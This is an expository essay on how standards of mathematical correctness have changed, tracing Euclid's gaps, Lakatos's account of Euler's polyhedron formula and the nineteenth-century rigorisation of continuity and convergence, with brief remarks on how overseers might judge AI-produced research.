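# How standards of correctness change in mathematics, and how to judge AI research on questions without settled criteria

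## What can change when a standard of correctness changes

A standard of correctness is the rules and practices that people in a field use to decide whether a result is right. Mathematics has a stricter standard than most fields, and mathematicians have revised it several times. Greek geometers relied on diagrams for inferences that nineteenth-century geometers would no longer make. The inventors of the calculus reasoned with infinitely small quantities, which later mathematicians replaced. More recently, mathematicians have had to decide how to treat proofs that only a computer can check.

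### The basic terms, with an example

Mathematical argument starts from axioms, which are statements that mathematicians accept without proof. A definition fixes what a word means. For example, a prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A theorem is a statement with a proof, which is an argument leading to it from axioms, definitions and earlier theorems. A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim is false.

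DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, use a short, flawed argument that there is no largest prime, a theorem that goes back to Euclid's *Elements* (about 300 BC). Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply together all the whole numbers from 1 to N, add 1, and call the result M. Dividing M by any number from 2 to N leaves a remainder of 1, so none of those numbers divides M. Therefore M is prime. But M is larger than N, which contradicts the assumption.

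The mistake is in "therefore M is prime". Take N = 5. Then M = 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121, and none of the numbers from 2 to 5 divides 121, yet 121 = 11 × 11. This is a counterexample to one step of the argument, but the theorem still holds because the step is easy to repair. Every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, and no prime divisor of M can be N or smaller, so some prime is larger than N. In the example, that prime is 11.

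The repaired version is an informal proof, an argument for human experts that leaves out routine steps. In a formal proof, every step follows a stated rule, so a machine can check it. People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants, the best known of which is Lean. DeDeo and Duede print a Lean version of Euclid's argument that begins by showing that M is at least 2. Hardly any human reader would ask about that, although the existence of a prime divisor depends on it. Such details accumulate. For the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a research-level result in combinatorics, DeDeo and Duede count seventeen labelled statements, such as theorems and lemmas, in the informal proof and at least 910 declarations in the Lean version.

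### Errors by the standard of the day and errors by a later one

The slip about M would have been a mistake in any century, since anyone who can multiply could have found 121. Professional mathematicians make such mistakes too. In the papers that founded algebraic topology, Henri Poincaré asserted that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as a sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) must be a sphere. He later found a counterexample. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, describe the claim as wrong by his own standards and those of his colleagues.

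Most of the problems in Euclid are of a different kind. The first proposition of the *Elements* builds an equilateral triangle on a segment AB. Euclid draws the circle around A that passes through B and the circle around B that passes through A, and takes C to be a point where they cross, so AC and BC are both equal to AB. Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2017) point out in *Proof-checking Euclid* that he cites no axiom, postulate or "common notion" to show that the circles cross. The reader sees the crossing in the figure, but that doesn't prove it, because in a plane that contained only points with rational coordinates the two circles would pass through each other without having a point in common. Beeson and colleagues fill the gap with an extra axiom: if one circle has a point inside a second circle and a point outside it, some point lies on both.

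David Hilbert had taken on the general problem in lectures of 1898–99. *The Foundations of Geometry* (Hilbert, 1950) starts from three systems of "things" called points, straight lines and planes, without explaining what they are. A proof may use only what the axioms state about them. One group of axioms governs the word "between", which Euclid's readers had understood from the drawing. One axiom in this group, which Moritz Pasch had studied in 1882, is that if a line in the plane of a triangle misses the corners and crosses one side, it also crosses one of the other two. Euclid never stated this, though it is obvious from a drawing.

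Euclid's method for halving a segment shows where such an axiom is needed. He builds an equilateral triangle on the segment, bisects the angle at the top, and takes the point where the bisector meets the base. He proves that the two halves are equal, but relies on the figure for the fact that the bisector meets the base between its ends. Hilbert's axioms of order allow a geometer to deduce this. Hilbert did not close every gap in Euclid's own arguments (he avoided axioms about circles and developed the subject by another route), and his list of axioms also needed correction. The American mathematician E. H. Moore showed that one of the axioms of order followed from the others, and later editions of Hilbert's book list it as a theorem.

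*A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (Avigad, Dean and Mumma, 2008) gives good reasons to hesitate before calling Euclid wrong. If the gaps in his proofs had left it unclear which inferences were admissible, readers should have disagreed about them, but for two thousand years, across several cultures, they mostly did not. The paper builds on work by Ken Manders to explain why. Euclid takes from the figure only facts that would survive a slightly careless drawing, for instance that a point lies between two others or that one angle contains another. He never takes from it that two lengths are equal. Avigad and colleagues wrote these habits down as exact rules and proved that the rules are adequate for ruler-and-compass geometry. Euclid's proof that a segment can be halved was correct by the standard of its own day, and it falls short only of a standard that came more than two thousand years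 later.

Euclid's method for bisecting an angle is harder to excuse. He marks equal lengths along the angle's two arms, builds an equilateral triangle on the line joining the marks, and connects the tip of that triangle to the corner of the angle. If the angle is 60 degrees and the triangle points back towards the corner, the tip and the corner are the same point, so there is no line to draw. A Greek geometer could have drawn that case, so the gap looks more like an ordinary oversight, though a competent reader would have repaired it by drawing the triangle on the other side. Beeson and colleagues judge the proof fatally flawed and replace it. Yet all 48 propositions of Book I are true. Beeson and colleagues proved every one of them, some in a different order, and checked the proofs with two proof assistants, HOL Light and Coq.

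### Four kinds of change

The history of Book I of Euclid's *Elements* involves four changes that are easy to confuse. The most obvious is a change in which steps are valid. A geometer could once see from the figure that one point lay between two others, but later had to derive it.

The meaning of the concepts can change as well. Euclid tried to define "point" and "line", while Hilbert left both undefined and used axioms to constrain their meaning. A shift in meaning can make a true sentence false, or a false one true, even if nobody made a mistake in reasoning. For example, in the eighteenth century Christian Goldbach counted 1 as a prime. The sentence "every whole number greater than 1 breaks up into primes in only one way" is false on his usage, since 6 is both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3, but true on the modern definition, which excludes 1.

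Who or what checks the proofs can also change. Euclid and Hilbert relied on readers, while Beeson and colleagues relied on programs. A new checker catches new mistakes but may miss others. Beeson and colleagues' first axioms for figures of equal area were inconsistent, which they discovered only when they tried to prove that the axioms hold in the ordinary coordinate plane.

Finally, mathematicians can change their minds about what counts as success. Many of the theorems in Hilbert's book were old, and it contained few new facts about triangles. His stated aim was to show what each group of axioms contributes. One result his translator singles out is that Euclidean geometry can be developed without the axiom of continuity.

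These changes can happen separately. Hilbert changed the permitted steps and the concepts but kept human readers as the judges. Beeson and colleagues changed the judges but otherwise stayed as close to Euclid as they could. The philosopher Philip Kitcher drew up a similar list. As Hadari and Koberda summarise it in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026), a mathematical practice consists of a language, a body of accepted statements, accepted forms of reasoning, important questions, and views about rigour and the goals of the subject. The list does not include checking as a separate item. José Ferreirós has similarly complained that Kitcher leaves the people who do the mathematics implicit, which is a serious omission in the computer age.

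### What makes an informal proof correct

An informal proof leaves out steps, so having every step on the page can't be what makes it correct. According to what philosophers call the Standard View, it is correct because it indicates a formal derivation that somebody could write out. Weatherall and Wolfson review several versions of this view, which differ in how close the proof must be to the derivation. Jody Azzouni holds that the proof signals that a derivation exists, while Yacin Hamami sets the stronger requirement that a routine translation could produce one. Andrew Aberdein stresses in *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (2019) that the thesis is only that the derivation exists, not that anyone knows it or could survey it. The view is attractive because it explains why mathematicians so reliably agree about which proofs work: they are all responding to the same fact.

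DeDeo and Duede object that the account leaves open which derivation counts. Their example is a faulty proof of a true theorem about primes. Lean has a formal proof of the theorem, so the faulty argument would pass if any derivation of the theorem were enough. The derivation therefore has to correspond to the particular argument, and DeDeo and Duede break this into two demands. Its final statement must adequately represent the theorem, and its steps must track those of the informal proof. People check both by inspection and testing, which gives good evidence but not the certainty that the account seemed to offer.

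Weatherall and Wolfson add that the account has the explanation backwards. Logicians designed formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already accepted, so the good fit between the two is an achievement of logic. They compare calling a proof incorrect because it can't be formalised to accusing Mercury of an error for departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicts. They grant that a proof nobody could formalise would be a sign that something was odd, so even people who reject formalisability as the meaning of "correct" can use formalisation as a test.

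On the rival account, correctness depends on the judgment of a competent community. The number theorist Andrew Granville, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Mathematical Proof Is a Social Compact*, says a proof is meant to persuade, and that mathematicians come to trust it because many of them have examined it from different angles. He doesn't consider formal derivation a more secure basis for correctness. In *Accepted proofs* (2023), he replies to Avigad, a leading defender of the Standard View, that this view depends on treating the derivation as infallible. Granville's extreme case is Shinichi Mochizuki, who in 2012 announced a proof of the abc conjecture, a major problem in number theory, in more than 500 pages that almost no one could follow. Two mathematicians later reported a gap that one of them called unfixable, and Mochizuki answered that they had misunderstood him. On the derivation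 account, his argument was right or wrong from the first day, whereas on Granville's account, an author who will not explain a proof is no longer taking part in the social process that establishes correctness.

Competent communities make mistakes, which is a problem for the community account. Contemporaries judged Augustin-Louis Cauchy's work on continuity rigorous, and *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (2022) reports that the Italian school reached an impasse for lack of rigour. If acceptance made a proof correct, nobody could find that a community had been wrong, only that it had changed its mind. Weatherall and Wolfson, who lean towards the community account, respond by defining mathematical correctness as what would survive indefinite scrutiny. They know of no error in a central, widely credited result that took more than a century of active research to find.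 Their definition allows for past mistakes, but no one can apply it when a proof first appears. Nor can anyone check a proof against a derivation that nobody has written. Both accounts therefore leave working mathematicians to judge by indirect signs, and they disagree mainly about what those signs are evidence of.

### Whether truth depends on time

In *Is Mathematical Truth Time-Dependent?*, the historian Judith Grabiner (1974) argues that a revolution took place between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mostly in the calculus, when mathematicians turned away from powerful techniques and novel results towards clear definitions and rigorous proofs. Euclid's case suggests that standards can change a good deal without changing what is true, since the propositions of Book I held up and only the standing of their proofs fell. The example of 1 and the primes is harder to reconcile with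 this view, although one can say that the same words express different claims in Goldbach's work and in a modern textbook. The calculus is harder still to reconcile with it. Weatherall and Wolfson regard some results of early nineteenth-century analysis as incorrect even though the community of the time accepted them, and they suggest, with some hesitation, that Cauchy would have agreed if someone had shown him the later arguments.

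Overseers must now deal with such questions quickly. They are the people and bodies, such as journal editors or an AI company's safety staff, that must decide whether to accept or act on an AI system's research. Hadari and Koberda recount that on October 6, 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture tied to the distribution of the primes, in about seventeen million lines of Lean. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, reports that automated submissions have overwhelmed journals and that several have stopped evaluating new manuscripts. In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can at least take over much of the checking. But most of philosophy and parts of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people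 intend, have no agreed test, so overseers there have to judge the work without agreement on what would make it correct.

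## Redefining a concept after a counterexample: Euler's formula for polyhedra

When mathematicians redefined "prime" to exclude 1, a false sentence became true. They have also changed definitions to protect a theorem from a counterexample, and in those cases it is harder to tell whether they learned something or only avoided admitting a mistake. The standard example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces, such as cubes and pyramids.

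In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that if a polyhedron has V vertices (corners), E edges and F faces, V − E + F seemed always to equal 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a square pyramid, 5 − 8 + 5 = 2. Euler tested the formula on prisms, pyramids and other solids. He admitted that he had no strict proof, and proposed one the following year.

In *Proofs and Refutations (I)* and three further instalments, the philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963) told the later history of the formula as a conversation between a teacher and his pupils, with the real events in the footnotes. He points out that mathematicians had to work out even the concepts the formula uses. Around 1639, René Descartes wrote down two facts that together give the formula, but he was thinking about angles and faces and never combined them. Euler had to introduce a word for the edge of a solid.

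### Cauchy's proof

Lakatos's teacher presents a version of Cauchy's 1811 proof. In this version the polyhedron is hollow and its surface is thin rubber, whereas Cauchy thought of the surface as rigid. Removing one face and stretching the rest flat lowers F by one and leaves V and E unchanged, so it is enough to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network. For a cube, the network is a small square inside a large one, with lines joining their corners, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.

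Next, we draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same. The cube needs five diagonals, which gives 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.

The last step is to remove the triangles one at a time, working from the outside. Removing a triangle with one outer edge takes away one edge and one face. Removing a triangle with two outer edges takes away two edges, one vertex and one face. Neither changes the total. The last triangle has a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the network's total was also 1, and the polyhedron's was 2.

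Each stage assumes something that Cauchy did not prove: that the surface will lie flat once it has lost a face, that a diagonal always cuts a face in two, and that the triangles can be removed in a suitable order. Even for the cube, some orders fail. In one bad order, removing the eighth of the ten triangles takes away two edges and no vertex, and leaves two separate triangles. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a step of the proof but not the formula, much as 121 refuted a step in the argument about primes. A global counterexample refutes the formula itself. Cauchy thought it trivial to find a good order, but no one proved that one always exists until 1941.

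Many nineteenth-century mathematicians considered Euler's formula settled. In 1890, about eighty years after counterexamples were first published, Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof had put the formula beyond doubt for all polyhedra.

### Solids that break the formula

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cubic hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
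| Picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Small stellated dodecahedron | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Small cube standing on a larger one | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Picture frame with ring-shaped front and back | 16 | 24 | 10 | 2 |

Simon Lhuilier published the hollow cube in 1812–13. He got the idea from a friend's mineral collection, where he saw crystals enclosed in larger, transparent ones. His paper also includes the picture frame. A frame made of four bars with mitred corners has 4 vertices and 4 edges at each joint, and 4 long edges and 4 faces on each bar, for a total of 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces.

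The small stellated dodecahedron, a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler described in 1619, has twelve five-pointed stars as faces, which pass through one another. Each star has 5 edges and shares each of them with one other star, so there are 12 × 5 ÷ 2 = 30 edges. The vertices are the 12 tips. Louis Poinsot pointed out in 1809, two years before Cauchy's proof, that the formula fails for it.

### Five responses

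The most direct response to the hollow cube is surrender, which means dropping the formula and starting again because it is false as a claim about all polyhedra. The logic is sound, but surrender discards a formula that holds for a great many solids, and Cauchy's argument evidently has something to do with why it holds.

Monster-barring means rejecting a counterexample by redefining the concept to exclude it. Jonquières treated a polyhedron as a surface, which makes the hollow cube two polyhedra, one inside the other. But two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) that share an edge form a single connected surface, and for them 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. August Möbius's definition of 1865 excluded them by requiring exactly two faces to meet at every edge. The picture frame meets that requirement, so Jonquières also required every point in space to lie on some plane that cuts the polyhedron in a single polygon.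 The frame fails this test because any plane through a point in its opening cuts its surface in two polygons. One can keep adding requirements indefinitely or, as Richard Baltzer in effect suggested in the early 1860s, count only solids that satisfy the formula as genuine polyhedra, which makes the formula true by definition and therefore uninformative.

Someone who practises exception-barring accepts that the picture frame is a polyhedron and narrows the theorem instead. Lhuilier listed the exceptions he knew, and he and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, believed the list was complete. It did not include the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later. A more cautious version restricts the theorem to convex polyhedra, those without dents or holes, but this leaves out too much. An L-shaped block is not convex, yet 12 − 18 + 8 = 2, and Cauchy's proof works for it unchanged.

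Monster-adjustment keeps the solid as a polyhedron but counts its faces, edges and vertices differently. The visible surface of the small stellated dodecahedron consists of 60 small triangles, with 90 edges and 32 vertices, and 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Poinsot himself seems to have switched to this way of counting, since in 1858 he announced that the formula held for every polyhedron, including star-shaped ones. Either way of counting is legitimate, but the only reason given for preferring the triangles was that they save the formula.

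Lakatos favours lemma-incorporation, which is finding the step of the proof that fails for the counterexample and making it a condition of the theorem. The picture frame with one face removed cannot be laid flat without tearing, so the theorem should be restricted to "simple" polyhedra, those that can. The small cube on the larger one is simple, yet its V − E + F is 3. The proof fails at the ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube, because a line from the inside of the ring to the outside does not cut it in two. The theorem therefore needs a second condition, that every diagonal divides its face in two. Such faces are called simply connected. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron with simply connected faces.

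A pupil then produces a cylinder. It has three faces (top, bottom and side), two circular edges and no vertices, so its total is 1. Once the bottom is removed, the rest can be flattened. A circle has no corners and therefore no diagonals, so it is vacuously true that all its diagonals divide it. The pupil who had been defending the theorem protests that he always meant there to be at least one diagonal. His classmates remind him that he used to mock the monster-barrers for saying such things.

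Lemma-incorporation therefore does not automatically prevent evasion. As another pupil remarks, the condition "has at least 17 edges" would also exclude the cylinder. It would exclude the ordinary cube too. A condition is worth adding only if some step of the proof uses it.

### Stretching a concept, and building one from a proof

Late in the dialogue, a pupil defends the monster-barrers, arguing that the first people to study the formula had in mind crystal-like solids without tunnels or ring-shaped faces, for which the formula was true and the proof was good. In the pupil's view, the critics changed the meaning of "polyhedron" by widening it to include picture frames. Lakatos calls this concept-stretching. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (2012) likewise describes monsters as objects that were not in mind when the conjecture was put forward. Adrien-Marie Legendre had made the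 stretching easy in 1794 by defining a polyhedron as any solid with plane faces, which covers far more than he intended.

If the pupil is right, no truth about polyhedra ever became false. The defence is incomplete, though, because Kepler's star-shaped solid is older than the formula, as Lakatos concedes in a footnote. Another drawback is that people who keep to the narrow meaning never find a reason to examine the flattening step, and Cauchy did not examine it.

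The condition "simple" excludes some polyhedra, but it also admits new objects. A map of countries on a globe has no flat faces or straight edges, and nobody before Cauchy would have called it a polyhedron, but his proof works on it as long as no country completely surrounds another. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could be bent, and Arthur Cayley added in 1861 that the edges could be curved. "Simple" is a proof-generated concept, which means its definition comes from what a proof turned out to need.

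Other proofs of Euler's formula may require different conditions on the polyhedron. Legendre's proof projects the polyhedron onto a sphere from a point inside, so it covers solids with an interior point from which the projected faces don't overlap. Gergonne's proof uses the view through one transparent face, so it covers solids whose whole interior is visible from a single face. Textbooks described them all as proofs of Euler's theorem, although they establish the formula for different classes of solids.

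### How topology absorbed the exceptions

Topology is the study of properties that survive bending and stretching without tearing. Topologists found a rule that also covers the picture frame, and a saw is enough to explain it. Saw through the mitred frame at one joint. It does not fall apart but becomes a bent bar with two new end faces. The 4 vertices and 4 edges at the joint now occur twice, so the count is 20 − 36 + 18 = 2. The extra vertices and edges cancel, and the two new faces account for the whole rise from 0 to 2. (Hoppe gave this argument in 1879, with soft clay and a thread.)

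Suppose a solid needs g such cuts before someone could inflate it into a ball. Each cut raises the total by 2, and the total at the end is 2, so at the start

V − E + F = 2 − 2g.

This holds for any closed orientable surface, meaning one with no boundary and two distinct sides, provided that each face is a disc. The number g counts the holes. Defining g by cuts improved on counting "tunnels", because when tunnels branch inside a solid, there may be no definite number of them.

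The formula 2 − 2g now explains most of the totals in the table. The picture frame has g = 1 and a total of 0. The hollow cube has two separate surfaces, each with a total of 2. If we treat each star in the small stellated dodecahedron as a pentagon whose sides cross, the twelve pentagons form a surface with g = 4 and a total of 2 − 8 = −6. The small cube on the larger one has a ring-shaped face, which is not a disc. Adding an edge across the ring makes it one, and the total becomes 16 − 25 + 11 = 2.

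The frame in the last row has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, yet its total is still 2. Adding the two missing edges changes the total to 16 − 26 + 10 = 0, the correct value for a surface with one hole. The tunnel and the ring-shaped faces both depart from Cauchy's assumptions, and their effects on the total had cancelled out. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), a post on the mathematics blog The n-Category Café, credits the formula with identifying a worthwhile class, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. That is true only if the faces must be discs, because otherwise the class would also include this frame.

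The rule does not apply to some of the proposed counterexamples, such as two tetrahedra that share an edge. Four faces meet at that edge, so the figure is not a surface in the required sense.

### Telling a fruitful redefinition from an evasion

Currie (1979), in *Lakatos's Philosophy of Mathematics*, asks what distinguishes interesting concept-stretching from stretching that is "merely vexatious". Someone could, for example, insist that continuous functions are polyhedra and ask how many faces they have. Currie doubts that general criteria exist. He suggests only that good stretching leads to interesting new conjectures, and admits that this answer is hardly satisfactory. The history of Euler's formula suggests three signs of good stretching that are more definite.

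One test is whether the new theorem covers more cases. Jonquières's definitions fail it, and the one with the planes even excludes some dented solids for which the formula holds. The rule with g passes easily. But extra cases count for much less when each needs its own correction than when one idea handles them all. J. C. Becker worked for years on a formula with correction terms for cuts and missing diagonals, and in 1869 he declared that he had brought the subject to a conclusion. He then learned that Lhuilier had known all of it more than fifty years earlier. One of Lakatos's pupils asks why anyone should add a term for ring-shaped faces instead of just drawing the missing lines.

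A second mark is that the new concept is useful in other proofs. Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, observes that a lemma hidden in one proof may also be hidden in others, which the new concept can then improve. His clearest example comes from Cauchy's work on series. For polyhedra, Becker took the idea of a simply connected region from Bernhard Riemann, who had used it in 1851 in his theory of functions of a complex variable. Lakatos reports no other use for Jonquières's planes. Usefulness in other proofs is hard to fake, but it can take decades to appear.

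The third mark is that the redefinition explains why the old statement failed. "No tunnels" excludes the picture frame but doesn't explain why a tunnel makes the formula fail. "Lies flat after losing a face" identifies the step in the proof that fails, and 2 − 2g gives the size of the error. This explanation also covers the frame in the last row, which satisfies the formula despite breaking two of Cauchy's assumptions. The third mark is the most useful early on, because anyone who has the proof and the counterexample can check it immediately. It isn't foolproof, since the pupil with the cylinder also had an explanation, which he made up afterwards.

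A definition used to dismiss a counterexample can also become the natural one later. Jonquières used "a polyhedron is a surface" to dismiss the hollow cube. As Lakatos notes, this became the natural definition once mathematicians were proving theorems about surfaces, and hollows then stopped being interesting. The marks therefore apply to a definition together with the theory around it, so an early verdict on a new definition has to be provisional, whether a mathematician or an AI system proposed it.

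### Objections to Lakatos

Lakatos held that informal mathematics in general, not only the study of polyhedra, grows as mathematicians criticise and improve guesses. Feferman replies that Lakatos works out only two cases in detail, and that much progress came about without counterexamples. Mathematicians gave imaginary numbers and the points at infinity of projective geometry rigorous foundations without responding to any specific refutation, and they developed group theory and linear algebra to organise what they already knew. Lakatos also dates the discovery of his method to 1847, so he can say little about how Archimedes or Euler made progress. The 2009 blog post makes a similar objection. It supports changes in which properties mathematicians treat as central, but doubts that proofs and refutations bring them about.

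Lakatos has a partial answer. The teacher in his dialogue grants that in mature theories a proof may leave the original conjecture unchanged. Another pupil shows how a theory can generate its own counterexamples, by gluing polyhedra together until the formula fails. But as a pupil rightly objects, the claim that mathematics grows by refutation becomes nearly empty if every extension of a theorem counts as the refutation of a narrower one. The polyhedra example shows one way concepts change, but the evidence doesn't support a general law.

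The dialogue doesn't follow the historical order. Poinsot's counterexample came before Cauchy's proof, but the pupils meet it afterwards. The pupils question Cauchy's steps within minutes, but Becker was the first to point out the hidden assumption about flattening, in 1869, more than half a century after Lhuilier's picture frame. Lakatos's footnotes supply most of these corrections, along with the remark that "actual history is frequently a caricature of its rational reconstructions". Currie defends the arrangement as a teaching device that runs from simple cases to complicated ones, but thinks Lakatos should have argued for his rules more on their merits and less on their fit with the past. The footnotes establish that real mathematicians made each of the main moves. They also show that counterexamples can be known for decades without anyone rereading the proof.

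The objection most relevant to modern mathematics is that an axiomatic theory, such as Hilbert's geometry, fixes its axioms and definitions before the proofs begin, so nobody can introduce a counterexample like the picture frame halfway through. Feferman says that the guessing ends when a mathematician completes a proof, and that proofs do reach a point where there is nothing left to improve. He also notes that Lakatos never says what makes one proof better than another. He thinks mathematicians have informal criteria for an adequate proof, that logic can explain these criteria, and that Lakatos must be relying on something similar.

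Lakatos would not have accepted the starting point, because he denied that an informal proof is a formal one with gaps. In a passage that Currie quotes, he compares the idea to treating a child as a miniature adult. But Feferman's point about finished proofs still holds. Once the definitions are fixed, whether a theorem follows from them is no longer a matter of endless guessing. The axioms don't settle whether the definitions were good ones. The definition of an ordinary polyhedron in the 1962 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* takes up 45 lines, and Lakatos complains that such definitions seldom mention the counterexamples, or "monsters", that led to them. A proof assistant can't judge whether a definition is good either. Under Baltzer's definition it would verify Euler's formula at once, because the theorem would only repeat the definition.

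## Demanding more of each step: limits and continuity in the nineteenth century

The history of Euler's formula is mostly about definitions, but in the calculus mathematicians also changed which steps a proof may contain. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed the calculus, the mathematics of slopes, areas and rates of change, in the late seventeenth century. People used it successfully for about 150 years without agreeing on why its central step was valid.

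### A quantity that is first something and then nothing

The derivative of a function is the slope of its graph. To find the derivative of x², let x increase by a small amount o. Then x² becomes x² + 2xo + o², an increase of 2xo + o². Dividing this by o, the increase in x, gives 2x + o. Letting o vanish then leaves 2x, which is the correct slope.

The philosopher George Berkeley objected in *The Analyst* (1734) that o cannot be both nonzero and zero. We may divide by o only if it is not zero, but the last step sets it to zero. The second assumption contradicts the first, so we should also discard everything we derived from the first. If o is zero from the start, nothing increases and there is nothing to divide. Leibniz's followers treated such increments as infinitesimals, quantities smaller than any ordinary positive number but not zero. Berkeley replied that he could not conceive of such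 a quantity, and that leaving out even a tiny quantity is an error.

He accepted the results, though, writing "I have no Controversy about your Conclusions, but only about your Logic". He also tried to explain why bad logic gave true answers. His example, the tangent to a parabola, can be checked with numbers. On the curve y² = x, the tangent at x = 1, y = 1 meets the horizontal axis 2 units to the left of x = 1. Let y increase by 0.1, so that x increases by 0.21. Leibniz's followers treated the short piece of curve as straight, which would make the distance 0.21 ÷ 0.1 = 2.1, slightly too much. But instead of the true increase in y, 0.1, they used the 0.105 given by their rule, which dropped the square of the increment, and 0.21 ÷ 0.105 is exactly 2. The two errors cancel however large the increments are. Berkeley concluded that the method gave true results but was not science, since its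 users did not know why it worked.

### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

Cauchy tried to make the subject more rigorous in his textbook *Cours d'analyse* (1821). He called a function continuous between two bounds if an infinitely small increase in x always produces an infinitely small increase in the function. Hollings notes in his Oxford lecture slides that this defines continuity on an interval, not at a single point. An infinite series converges if its partial sums, the sums of its first n terms, approach a fixed number as n increases. That number is the sum of the series, and the remainder is the difference between it and the nth partial sum.

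One of Cauchy's theorems concerns a convergent series whose terms are continuous functions of x. The theorem is that the sum is continuous too. The argument is short, and the online reference article nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* sets it out clearly. Write s(x) for the sum and sₙ(x) for the partial sum. Then

s(x + h) − s(x) = [s(x + h) − sₙ(x + h)] + [sₙ(x + h) − sₙ(x)] + [sₙ(x) − s(x)].

The first and last brackets are small when n is large, because the series converges at x + h and at x. The middle bracket is small when h is small, because a sum of n continuous functions is continuous. So the left side is small, and s is continuous.

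In 1826 the Norwegian mathematician Niels Henrik Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem "suffers exceptions". He gave the series

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous. For x between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π from below. At π every term is 0, so the sum is 0, and just above π the sum is close to −π/2. Joseph Fourier already knew series of this kind.

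Sørensen's *The Mathematics of Niels Henrik Abel* (2010) treats the footnote as part of a wider change in which concepts replaced formulas as the basic objects of mathematics. A theorem about all convergent series of continuous functions covers every series that fits the definitions, including ones its author never had in mind. Abel proved that the sum is continuous only for power series, which have the form c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + …, and he did not say which step of Cauchy's proof had failed.

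### The order of the quantifiers

A simpler series shows what goes wrong. Cayley, in *The collected mathematical papers of Arthur Cayley*, used (1 − x) + (1 − x)x + (1 − x)x² + … for x between 0 and 1. The first n terms add up to 1 − xⁿ. If x is less than 1, the sum is therefore 1 and the remainder is xⁿ. At x = 1 every term is 0, and so is the sum. The number of terms needed to bring the remainder below 0.01 depends heavily on x:

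| x | Terms needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 4,603 |
| 1 | 0 |

Some number of terms is enough for each x, but no single number is enough for all of them. Mathematicians now distinguish two kinds of convergence accordingly. In both, the remainder |s(x) − sₙ(x)| must be less than ε, where ε is any positive number, however small:

- Pointwise convergence: for every ε > 0 and every x, there is an N such that the remainder is less than ε for every n ≥ N. In symbols, ∀ε ∀x ∃N ∀n ≥ N.
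- Uniform convergence: for every ε > 0 there is an N such that, for every x, the remainder is less than ε for every n ≥ N. In symbols, ∀ε ∃N ∀x ∀n ≥ N.

The phrases "for every" and "there is" are quantifiers, and the two definitions differ only in the order of these quantifiers. N may depend on x if it comes after x, but if it comes before, the same N must work for every x.

Cauchy's proof needs the uniform version for the first bracket. We have to choose n before h, because how small h must be depends on n. But the first bracket is the remainder at x + h, and pointwise convergence guarantees only that it is small when n is large enough for that point. The n we chose may be too small. If we increase it, we may have to shrink h, which moves the point and can change the n we need. In Cayley's series, take x = 1 and a nearby point y = 1 + h below it. The first bracket is yⁿ and the middle one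 is 1 − yⁿ. They add up to 1, so they can't both be small. With uniform convergence, we can choose an n that works at every point, then choose h, and the proof works.

In 1847, twenty-one years after Abel's footnote, Philipp Seidel in Germany and George Stokes in England both saw that a series converges more and more slowly near a jump in its sum, as in the table. Seidel found the hidden assumption by going back through the proof. In Lakatos's terms, this was lemma-incorporation, and uniform convergence is a proof-generated concept.

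*A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours* (2021) describes Cauchy as "curiously silent" on the theorem for several decades. In 1853 he published a new version, which requires the sum of the terms from the nth up to any later one to "always" become infinitely small when n is infinitely large. He tested this condition on sin x + ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x + …, which is Abel's series with x measured backwards from π. At x = 1/n, the remainder after n terms approaches about 0.62 as n grows, not zero, so the series fails the new condition and is no exception to the new theorem. This revision gives some support to Weatherall and Wolfson's guess that Cauchy would have accepted later criticism.

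### Epsilons, and a curve with no tangent

Karl Weierstrass, who taught in Berlin, replaced infinitely small quantities with inequalities between ordinary numbers. In his approach, a function f is continuous at a if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |f(x) − f(a)| < ε whenever |x − a| < δ. Inequalities also define the derivative. For x² and a nonzero increase h, the quotient ((x + h)² − x²)/h equals 2x + h, which differs from 2x by exactly |h|. The difference is less than ε whenever 0 < |h| < ε, and this is what it means to call 2x the limit of the quotient as h approaches 0. Berkeley's objection no longer applies because h is never zero.

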